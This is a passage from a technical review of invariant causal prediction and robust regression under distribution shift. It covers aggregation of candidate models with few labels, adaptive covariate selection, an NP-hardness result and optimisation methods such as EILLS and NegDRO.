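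3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that favours those with low error.
4. Discard every candidate whose predictions are further from this average than a distance of order log(m)/n, where m is the number of candidates in the average.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the survivors. If a round removes nothing, return the average. If a round would remove everything, return the candidate closest to the average.

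Step 2 protects against doing worse than local training. The local regression's regret, measured against the best linear predictor for the new environment, is of order d/n, so a candidate close to the local regression cannot be much worse. Step 4 applies a stricter limit. With 50 features and eight remaining candidates, the permitted distance is about 24 times smaller than in step 2, ignoring constants.

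The average in step 3 can give each candidate a weight proportional to exp(−n · error/β), where n is the number of labels, error is the candidate's mean squared error on them, and β is a constant. With 20 labels and β = 2, a candidate whose error is 0.3 above the lowest gets about 5 percent of the best candidate's weight. Stabilized regression has to set its weights without labels from the new environment.

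### How many labels are enough

Kostin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret of the result is at most the smaller of two quantities:

- a constant times d/n, which is the local regression's rate
- the best candidate's regret, plus the largest margin too small for the procedure to detect, plus an error that vanishes as the training data grow

If the best candidate has very little regret and training data are plentiful, the procedure can detect margins of order log(m)/n, where m now counts the candidates that survive step 2. When every margin is larger than that, the procedure matches the best candidate. The proof assumes bounded variables and requires at least about d·log(d) labels, a minimum that does not depend on the desired prediction accuracy. With 50 features, the local regression needs about 5,000 labels to reduce its regret to 0.01. The procedure could reach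 the same regret with about 200, again ignoring constants, if the collection contains a good enough candidate and the margins are large.

The theorem does not require any candidate to be invariant. Causal knowledge helps by putting a good candidate into a small collection, and the size of the collection matters only through its logarithm. This weak dependence on size is useful because causal knowledge may not shrink the collection much. Kostin and colleagues construct a case where the analyst knows the whole graph and knows that only one feature can shift. Even then, a collection guaranteed to contain the best subset for every possible shift must include more than half of all subsets, which means at least 513 of 1,024 when there are ten features.

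No algorithm can do much better when the margin is small. The proof uses two groups of equal size and two possible new environments. In one environment, the mean of Y is a in the first group and 0 in the second, and in the other the means are swapped. Each of the two candidates is correct in one environment, and the margin between them is a². At a margin of 0.01, a is 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from 0 when Y has a standard deviation of about 1. With six labels, any rule that picks one candidate is wrong at least 7/16 of the time in one of the environments, even with unlimited training data. With ten labels, a rule that may average the candidates or return something else still has a regret of at least an eighth of the margin with probability 3/8 or more.

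A user who cannot tell two candidates apart loses at most the difference in their performance by choosing the wrong one. Smaller differences take more labels to detect, so the user is most likely to have too few labels when the choice matters least.

### The comparison with cross-validation

A simpler approach is to pick the candidate with the lowest error on the new labels, as in cross-validation. Its general guarantee has an error of order √(log(m)/n) for m candidates and n labels, so it may need margins of that size. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, a margin of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 labels, compared with about 100 for the aggregation procedure. With 1,024 candidates, the logarithm raises these figures to about 69,000 and 690.

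Cross-validation needs that many labels only in unfavourable cases. Suppose Y has variance 1 and mean 0.0025 in the new environment, and the two candidates always predict 1 and −1. Their risks differ by 0.01, but the difference between their squared errors on a single example is 4Y, which has a standard deviation of 4. The standard error of the average difference therefore falls to 0.01 only with 160,000 labels. Averaging the candidates avoids this problem because it predicts 0, which has far lower risk than either.

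Now suppose the mean of Y is 0 and the candidates predict 0 and 0.1. The margin is again 0.01, but the difference in squared errors has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so 400 labels are enough. Cross-validation is therefore also fast when the best candidate is close to the best linear predictor. The theorem guarantees that the new procedure matches the best candidate only when that candidate's regret is small compared with the margins or with log(m)/n, which is a similar condition. So in the problems where the new procedure is most useful according to the theorem, cross-validation probably needs far fewer than 100 times as many labels.

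### Large shifts and small samples

Large shifts make unstable candidates easy to recognise. Kostin and colleagues consider linear models in which a shift of size t is added to some features. The risk of almost any non-invariant candidate then grows in proportion to t². Beyond the minimum sample size, about log(m)/t² labels are therefore enough to do at least as well as the worst invariant candidate. But a large shift does not help choose among the invariant candidates. In the running example, the margin between {X1} and {X1, X3} is 1/2 for any value of c.

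They illustrate this with a version of the running example in which Y has two parents. Only the first parent shifts between the two training environments, but both parents and one child shift by t in the new environment. Invariant causal prediction returns only the first parent, and a regression on that parent fails when the second parent shifts. The candidate collection consists of the eight subsets that contain the first parent, so it still includes the best invariant subset.

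With four labels, the procedure came close to the regression on all the features when t was small and to the best invariant regression when t was large. At intermediate shifts it did worse than the best invariant regression, especially with larger collections. With eight labels, the errors at intermediate shifts were much lower.

### Labels in real experiments

Kostin and colleagues also tested the procedure on the light tunnel, predicting one sensor's reading. They trained on three environments with 10,000 observations each and used the subsets that passed an invariance test as candidates. In a new environment with a strong shift, pooled regression had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and the regression on the intersection of the candidates. The aggregation procedure had a low error with few labels, and with more labels it did better than picking the candidate with the lowest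 error.

A second experiment used features from CLIP, a pretrained image model, to predict the brightness of the tunnel's light from photographs. The 21 candidates came from applying three training methods to every combination of three training environments. When trained on all three environments, the methods produced very similar models with high errors in the new environment. With labels, picking the candidate with the lowest error sometimes did worse than local training. Only the aggregation procedure shifted successfully from the best candidate when labels were few to the local model when there were more. These results are averages over only five runs.

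The third experiment used gene activity in single human cells, with 5 to 60 labels from the new environment. No subset of the nine genes passed the invariance test, so all 512 subsets were candidates. The experiment therefore tests aggregation when invariance has not narrowed the candidates.

The experiments used a variant of the procedure. The theorem requires the cutoffs in steps 2 and 4 to exceed constants that a user cannot know. Kostin and colleagues instead based the cutoffs on an estimate of the noise variance, because this worked best in practice. They also used exponential weights, which achieve the fast rate on average but not always with high probability.

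### Borrowing only the invariant part

The aggregation procedure uses the new labels to evaluate regressions trained in other environments. An older method from Rojas-Carulla and colleagues instead combines both sources of data in one regression. It uses data from all environments to learn the relation between Y and an invariant subset, and data from the new environment alone to learn how the other features relate to Y.

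In the running example, only the constant c has to be estimated from the new environment. Averaging X2 − Y over n labelled examples gives an estimate of c with variance 1/n. Subtracting this estimate from X2 and then averaging the three features gives an error of 1/3 + 1/(9n). With one labelled example, the error would be 0.44, which is lower than the 0.5 from using {X1, X3}.

In general, the analyst may not know which part of a feature's relation to Y has changed. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore treat this as a missing-data problem. Let S be an invariant subset:

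1. Delete the features outside S from the training data and treat their values as missing. Keep all the features in the new environment.
2. Pool the data and choose a starting estimate of the covariances between all the variables.
3. Replace each missing value with its expected value given Y and the features in S, and keep track of the remaining uncertainty.
4. Re-estimate the covariances, and repeat step 3 until they settle.
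5. Compute the regression of Y on all the features from the final covariances.

This works because the remaining training data contain only Y and the features in S, so they look exactly as they would if the other features had been related to Y and S in the same way as in the new environment. Because S is invariant, Y would then have the same distribution given all the features in every environment, so the analyst can pool the data. If several subsets pass the invariance test, the analyst can choose among them by cross-validation on the new labels.

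A more direct approach copies the coefficients learned in training into the new environment's covariance matrix. This often did worse than local training, partly because the resulting matrix was often not a valid covariance matrix.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tested the missing-data method in simulations with six environments, six features and between 50 and 1,000 labelled examples per environment. It performed well, but its mean error did not differ significantly from that of an established method that learns shared features. A version given the true causes and 900 examples per environment usually beat the local regression, and when it lost, the difference was small. The advantage grew with the size of the invariant subset. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues give no theoretical guarantee for the method. Every environment also had the same number of labels, so the results are little evidence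 of how it performs when a new environment has far fewer labels than the others.

The method can also use unlabelled examples, by treating Y as missing. In the running example, X2 − (X1 + X3)/2 has mean c, so a user can estimate c without seeing Y. With n unlabelled examples, the error is 1/3 + 1/(6n), almost as low as with labels. This works because the invariant subset's predictions can replace the missing values of Y.

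### When some causes are hidden

Sometimes no invariant subset exists. If a cause of Y is unrecorded and its distribution changes, even the recorded causes have an unstable relation to Y. In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) suggest this as one reason for Nastl and Hardt's finding that models restricted to causal features often predict worse than models with all the features. A feature that is not a cause may carry information about the unrecorded cause, so leaving it out can make predictions worse overall.

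Their main example has a hidden cause H, a recorded cause A and a feature X that depends on both:

- Y = H + A + noise
- X = H − A + noise

H, A and the noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the mean of H moves by m, the mean of Y given A also moves by m. The mean of Y given A and X moves by only m/2, because X partly reflects the change in H. Neither {A} nor {A, X} is invariant, but {A, X} is less affected.

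X makes predictions worse if X itself is measured less accurately. The table gives the errors of the two regressions when they are trained without any shifts.

| Change in the new environment | A alone | A and X |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1.5 |
| mean of H moves by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| X gains noise of variance 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| X gains noise of variance 16 | 2 | 5.5 |

The user should drop X when its extra noise has a variance above 2, and can detect this using only the features, without labels from the new environment. The variance of X minus the variance of A is normally 2, and extra noise in X raises this difference by the variance of that noise. A shift in the mean of H does not change the difference, and neither does extra noise in A, which raises both variances equally. So the user can keep X as long as the difference is below 4.

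### Learning when to trust a feature

Zuo and Wang learn such rules from data. Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection, needs labels in many training environments but none in the new one:

1. Fit a regression for each subset to the pooled training data.
2. Summarise the features in each training environment, for instance by their means, standard deviations and correlations.
3. Record the error of every regression in every training environment.
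4. Train a model, such as a decision tree, that takes an environment's summary and selects the regression with the lowest expected error. It can also return weights for averaging the regressions.
5. Compute the summary for the new environment and apply the model.

The method does not test for invariance or require knowledge of which features are causes, but it does need some training environments in which the unreliable features fail. Zuo and Wang prove that the method's average risk approaches that of the best rule of the chosen type as the number of environments and the number of observations in each grow. This guarantee assumes that the new environment comes from the same distribution as the training environments, so it covers average performance but not the worst case.

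They simulated the example above with shifts in the mean of H and extra noise in A or X. For each type of shift, the standard setting had 20 training environments with 100 observations each. The table gives the mean squared error across 60 new environments.

| Training data | Adaptive selection | A alone | A and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard setting | 2.11 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| shifts at most half as large | 2.10 | 3.49 | 2.33 |
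| no shifts | 2.42 | 3.83 | 2.42 |
| 5 environments per type, very noisy Y | 2.80 | 3.52 | 2.49 |

The method performed well even when the training shifts were weaker than those in the new environments. Without any training shifts, it could not learn when to drop X. With few environments and very noisy outcomes, it learned a poor rule and would have done better by always keeping X.

A more flexible alternative, the contextual predictor, lets every regression coefficient vary with the summary. Its error in the standard setting was 1.81, compared with 2.11 for adaptive selection. It can reduce the weight on X gradually as X gets noisier, while adaptive selection can only keep or drop X. But this flexibility is risky when there are many coefficients to learn or when the new shifts are larger than those in training. With eight irrelevant features added, its error rose to 3.02, compared with 2.15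 for adaptive selection.

### Bicycle rentals and incomes

In a test on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, Zuo and Wang used four weather features and treated each of 730 days as an environment. They held out blocks of 146 consecutive days. No subset passed the invariance test, so invariant causal prediction could only predict the mean.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 |
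| Adaptive selection | 33.78 |
| Pooled least squares | 35.08 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 |

Adaptive selection had about 4 percent less error than pooled least squares, and the contextual predictor had 13 percent less. When tuned, adaptive selection always averaged over subsets instead of picking one. These results support adapting to each day's weather, but they do not favour doing so by choosing features.

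The other test was to predict log income from census records of 1.66 million people, with the 50 American states and Puerto Rico as environments. A neural network learned the summary. There were too many feature subsets to list, so the method adjusted a weight for each of 590 feature columns. The method's error was 0.6140, compared with 0.6134 for the contextual predictor and 0.6165 for pooled least squares. These differences are small compared with the variation between groups of held-out states.

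The contextual predictor can be very inaccurate when it has to extrapolate. With a simpler, fixed summary, its average error almost doubled to 1.18, mainly because Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states. The predictor's error on Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for adaptive selection and 0.78 for pooled least squares.

### Shifts that look the same without labels

Two shifts can have the same effect on the features but require different choices. In the example with the hidden cause, suppose that either H or X gains noise of variance 16. The variance of X rises by 16 in both cases, and the joint distribution of A and X is the same. The regression on A and X has an error of 5.5 either way. The regression on A alone has an error of 18 if the noise is in H, but 2 if it is in X.

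No rule based on unlabelled data can choose correctly in both cases, and the contextual predictor has the same limitation. When Zuo and Wang included both shifts in a simulation, adaptive selection made each choice equally often under either shift, and its error lay between those of the two fixed regressions. Knowing which shift is possible would resolve the ambiguity, as would a few labels. The margins here are 12.5 and 3.5, so about ten labelled examples would usually show whether the error of the regression on A alone is closer to 18 or to 2.

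## How can the search be made affordable?

Each extra feature doubles the number of subsets, so 15 features have 32,768 subsets and 30 have about a billion. A computer that tests 1,000 subsets per second would need half a minute for 15 features, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* that two exhaustive methods took more than half an hour with 25 features. The practical limit is often about 15 features. Pfister and colleagues screen the features first when there are more than 15, and Zhang and colleagues kept only 10 or 15 for the exhaustive methods in their comparison.

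### What screening can remove

Screening is safe if it keeps the whole Markov blanket of Y, but it can miss needed features with small coefficients.

Suppose that in the running example X2 measures Y with a noise variance of only 0.01, and that c is −0.1 in one training environment and 0.1 in the other. The pooled regression gives X2 a weight of 0.96 and X1 and X3 weights of only about 0.02 each. With limited data, a screen could therefore discard both features of the stable blanket and keep the unstable one.

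Screening also fails when it keeps fewer features than Y has parents. In one simulation by Zhang and colleagues, Y had 12 parents among 30 features, so a method restricted to the 10 top-ranked features could not find them all.

### A limit on fast algorithms

No fast algorithm can solve the problem in general unless a famous conjecture is false. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, consider a simplified task with two environments and exactly known covariances. The task is to decide whether any subset has the same least-squares coefficients in both environments, with at least one coefficient nonzero.

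They prove that this task is NP-hard, even though the model is linear. If an algorithm could solve it in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, then every problem whose solutions can be checked that quickly could also be solved that quickly. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a search for an invariant subset. The puzzle consists of k clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. The translation works as follows:

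1. Three variables can take eight combinations of values, and seven of them satisfy a given clause. Create one feature for each of these seven, for every clause, and add one extra feature. This gives 7k + 1 features.
2. In the first environment, make all features uncorrelated with variance 1, and give each a covariance of 1 with Y. A regression on any subset then has coefficients that all equal 1.
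3. In the second environment, add a covariance of 1 between any two features that conflict, either because they belong to the same clause or because they give a shared variable opposite values.
4. Give the extra feature a covariance of 1/2 with every other feature, and set the covariances with Y so that each of the other features' equations needs exactly this 1/2. Conflicts contribute only whole numbers, so coefficients of 1 fit only if the subset includes the extra feature and has no conflicts. The extra feature's own equation then requires exactly k other features.

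An invariant subset therefore contains one satisfying combination per clause. These combinations agree with each other, so together they solve the puzzle. One example puzzle, with nine clauses and a single solution, becomes a problem with 64 features. Only one of the about 18 quintillion non-empty subsets of these features is invariant.

Because each solution corresponds to exactly one subset, the task stays hard even when at most one non-empty subset is invariant, so the difficulty does not come from having many candidates. Gu and colleagues show that the task also stays hard if the risks must be equal, if each feature is correlated with only a few others, or if every non-invariant subset is clearly unstable.

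Approximate answers are no easier to find. With d features, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to get within a squared distance of about d^(−ε) of an invariant predictor, for any fixed ε above zero, unless the conjecture is false. More data would not help, since the algorithm is already given the exact covariances. In ordinary sparse regression, by contrast, the Lasso is fast, and its prediction error shrinks as the sample grows even when it selects some wrong features.

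This worst-case result rules out a fast method that succeeds on every data set, but real data may be much easier than a logic puzzle. The methods below either make further assumptions or accept that some problems will take a very long time.

### Searching only small subsets

Gu and colleagues propose invariance-guided regularisation, which examines only subsets of at most k features. With 100 features and k = 2, there are 5,050 such subsets, compared with about 10³⁰ in total. For each feature j, the method finds the most stable small subset that contains it, and measures how much that subset's regression changes between environments. This gives a weight w_j. The method then minimises

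½ · pooled squared error + γ · Σ w_j·|β_j|,

where β_j is the coefficient of feature j. This is a Lasso with a heavier penalty on less stable features. At γ = 0 it is pooled regression, and at a large enough γ it excludes every feature with a positive weight.

Two conditions ensure that a large γ gives the invariant predictor:

- Any subset containing a feature that is correlated with the noise in Y, such as a child of Y, must have coefficients that change between environments.
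- Each feature of the invariant predictor must belong to some invariant subset of at most k features.

With k = 1, the second condition holds if Y's parents are uncorrelated with each other in every environment. Suppose instead that Y = P + Q + noise, where P and Q each have variance 1. If their correlation is 0 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, the slope of Y on either parent alone rises from 1 to 1.5, so the method penalises both. With k = 2, it also examines {P, Q}, which is invariant, and penalises neither parent.

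Smaller values of γ give compromises. In an example from Gu and colleagues, X1 again causes Y, and Y affects X2 and X3. From the first training environment to the second, the effect on X2 falls from 0.67 to 0.5 and the effect on X3 from 0.67 to 0.25. The table gives the solutions for k = 1 and their mean squared errors. The new environments are like the second training environment, except that one or both effects change sign.

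| γ | Weights on X1, X2, X3 | Training | X3's effect reversed | Both effects reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43, 0.75, 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 3.49 |
| 1 | 0.63, 0.63, 0 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 2.40 |
| 3.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 1 the method has dropped the less stable child but kept the other, which is the best choice if only X3's effect reverses.

Gu and colleagues tested the method on the daily returns of two property companies. The features for each company were the returns of the other and of 98 more large companies, plus all the previous day's returns. In the worst of four later periods, the method explained an average of 13 percent of the variance for one company and 5 percent for the other. Each of the four competing methods did worse than predicting zero for at least one company. On four climate variables, the method's error was about 3 percent below that of the next-best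 method. These tests cover one stretch of 800 days and one test year, and they do not include a comparison with an exhaustive search.

### Least squares with an invariance penalty

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, turn the choice of a subset into a single optimisation problem. Their method, EILLS, minimises

Σ_e E_e[r²] + γ · Σ_j Σ_e (E_e[r·X_j])²,

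where r is the prediction error, e runs over the environments and j runs over the features with non-zero coefficients. The second term is zero if the errors are uncorrelated with every selected feature in every environment. The coefficients are then the least-squares solution in each environment, so the penalty enforces equal coefficients. The first term stops the method from simply selecting nothing.

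EILLS assumes a linear relation between Y and its parents, with noise that has mean zero given the parents. It makes no assumption about how the environments differ beyond the first of the two conditions above. Two environments can be enough. With a suitable γ, the estimation error shrinks at the same rate as in ordinary linear regression. With an extra penalty on the number of features, the method can select the right subset even when there are more features than observations.

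These guarantees apply only to the global minimum. The penalty on a feature applies whenever its coefficient differs from zero, so finding that minimum still requires trying every subset. A faster approximate version exists, but Zhang and colleagues found that it rarely selected any features in their experiments. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (Fu and Jiang, 2026) extends the penalty from the mean of Y to its quantiles, and its guarantees also require the global minimum.

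### Negative weights on environments

The method of Wang and colleagues, NegDRO, avoids subsets altogether. Like distributionally robust optimization, it minimises the largest weighted average of the environments' risks, but it allows each weight to fall to −γ, provided that the weights sum to 1. The objective is then equal to

largest risk + γ · (number of environments) · (largest risk − average risk).

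With two environments and γ = 2, a predictor with risks of 0.8 and 1.2 scores 2.0, while a predictor with a risk of 1 in both environments scores 1.0. A large γ therefore favours predictors with equal risks.

NegDRO needs stronger assumptions than EILLS about how environments differ. All relations between the variables must be linear, and environments may differ only through disturbances added to the features. The disturbances in one group of environments must also be stronger in every direction, on some weighted average, than those in another group. Two environments are enough if one disturbs every feature more strongly than the other. Three environments that each disturb a different one of three features are not enough unless an undisturbed environment is added. In return for these assumptions, NegDRO allows hidden variables to influence both Y and the features.

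The objective isn't convex, so gradient descent could normally get stuck at a poor solution. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, if γ is large and the objective is smoothed slightly, every point where the smoothed objective's gradient is zero is close to the causal coefficients. Gradient descent can therefore find a good solution in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. This is consistent with the hardness result because the assumptions exclude the hard cases.

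### Mixed-integer programming

Zhang and colleagues keep the search over subsets but use an optimisation solver that can skip large parts of it. They give each subset an invariance score, which adds up the squared differences between environments in its least-squares coefficients and in its risk. The method minimises

pooled squared error + γ · invariance score + λ · number of features.

The solver represents each feature by a variable that is 1 if the subset includes it and 0 otherwise. It first allows any value between 0 and 1, which gives a convex problem that is easy to solve. The minimum of this problem is a lower bound on the objective for all the subsets under consideration. If the best subset found so far has an objective of 0.50 and the bound for all subsets containing X2 is 0.55, the solver can discard those subsets, half of the total, in one step. A user can also stop early and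 know that the current answer is no further from the optimum than the gap between its objective and the lowest remaining bound.

The assumptions are similar to those of EILLS, but the identification condition is weaker because a difference in either the coefficients or the risk is enough to reveal an unstable subset. If there is enough data and the parents' effects are not too small, the method selects exactly the parents.

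Computing time still rises steeply with the number of features. Zhang and colleagues used the exact solver for 20 variables and a heuristic for larger problems. The heuristic adds or removes one feature at a time, much like the greedy search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. Its estimates were about as accurate as the exact solver's, but on its own it gives no bound on how far its solution is from the optimum.

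In simulations with ten environments, the heuristic recovered the parents more accurately than the other methods as the number of features grew, and it was the fastest method below 50 features. However, the comparison favoured the heuristic, because screening had removed parents before the exhaustive methods ran and the shifts violated NegDRO's assumptions. The heuristic also found the causes of a sensor reading in the light tunnel most accurately once there were enough environments. That experiment had only 11 features, so it doesn't test how well the heuristic scales.

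A second procedure tests which features are parents. For each feature, the solver finds the lowest invariance score among the subsets that omit it. If that score is high, every invariant subset must contain the feature, so it is a parent. The procedure targets the same intersection of invariant subsets as invariant causal prediction and, with large samples, gives the same guarantee against false causes. It needs one optimisation per feature instead of one test per subset.

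### Which kind of instability each method detects

These methods compare coefficients or risks, while the subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compares the residuals of a pooled regression. Each comparison can miss an unstable feature. The table shows three cases in which Y = X1 + noise, with values for the first and second environments.

| Feature used alone | Slope | Risk of pooled regression | Pooled residuals |
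|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy of X1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 2.25, 2.25 | same distribution |
| Child of Y with changing effect and noise | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1.5 | different variance |
| X2 in the running example, c = −1 and 1 | 0.67, 0.67 | 1, 1 | different mean |

The first two cases come from Zhang and colleagues. In the first, the variance of X1 rises from 1 to 4 while the variance of the copying noise falls from 4 to 1. The residuals then have the same distribution, so a test on them would accept the feature at any sample size. In the second, the coefficients are equal, and EILLS often selected the child in simulations based on this case.

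In the third case, only the intercept changes. EILLS and invariance-guided regularisation can detect this only if every subset includes a constant term and the analyst does not centre each environment separately. Gu and colleagues did centre the stock returns this way. An extended version of Zhang and colleagues' score also compares mean residuals, so it can detect the instability in all three cases.

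The methods also estimate different things. Suppose one environment of the running example is undisturbed, and another adds random disturbances to X1 and X2 but not to X3. The invariant subsets are {X1} and {X1, X3}. With unlimited data and a large γ, EILLS, NegDRO and the mixed-integer estimator all return the best invariant predictor, (X1 + X3)/2. The mixed-integer test returns only X1, the true parent. Invariance-guided regularisation returns X1 if k = 1 and (X1 + X3)/2 if k = 2. If the second environment also disturbed X3, all these methods would return X1.
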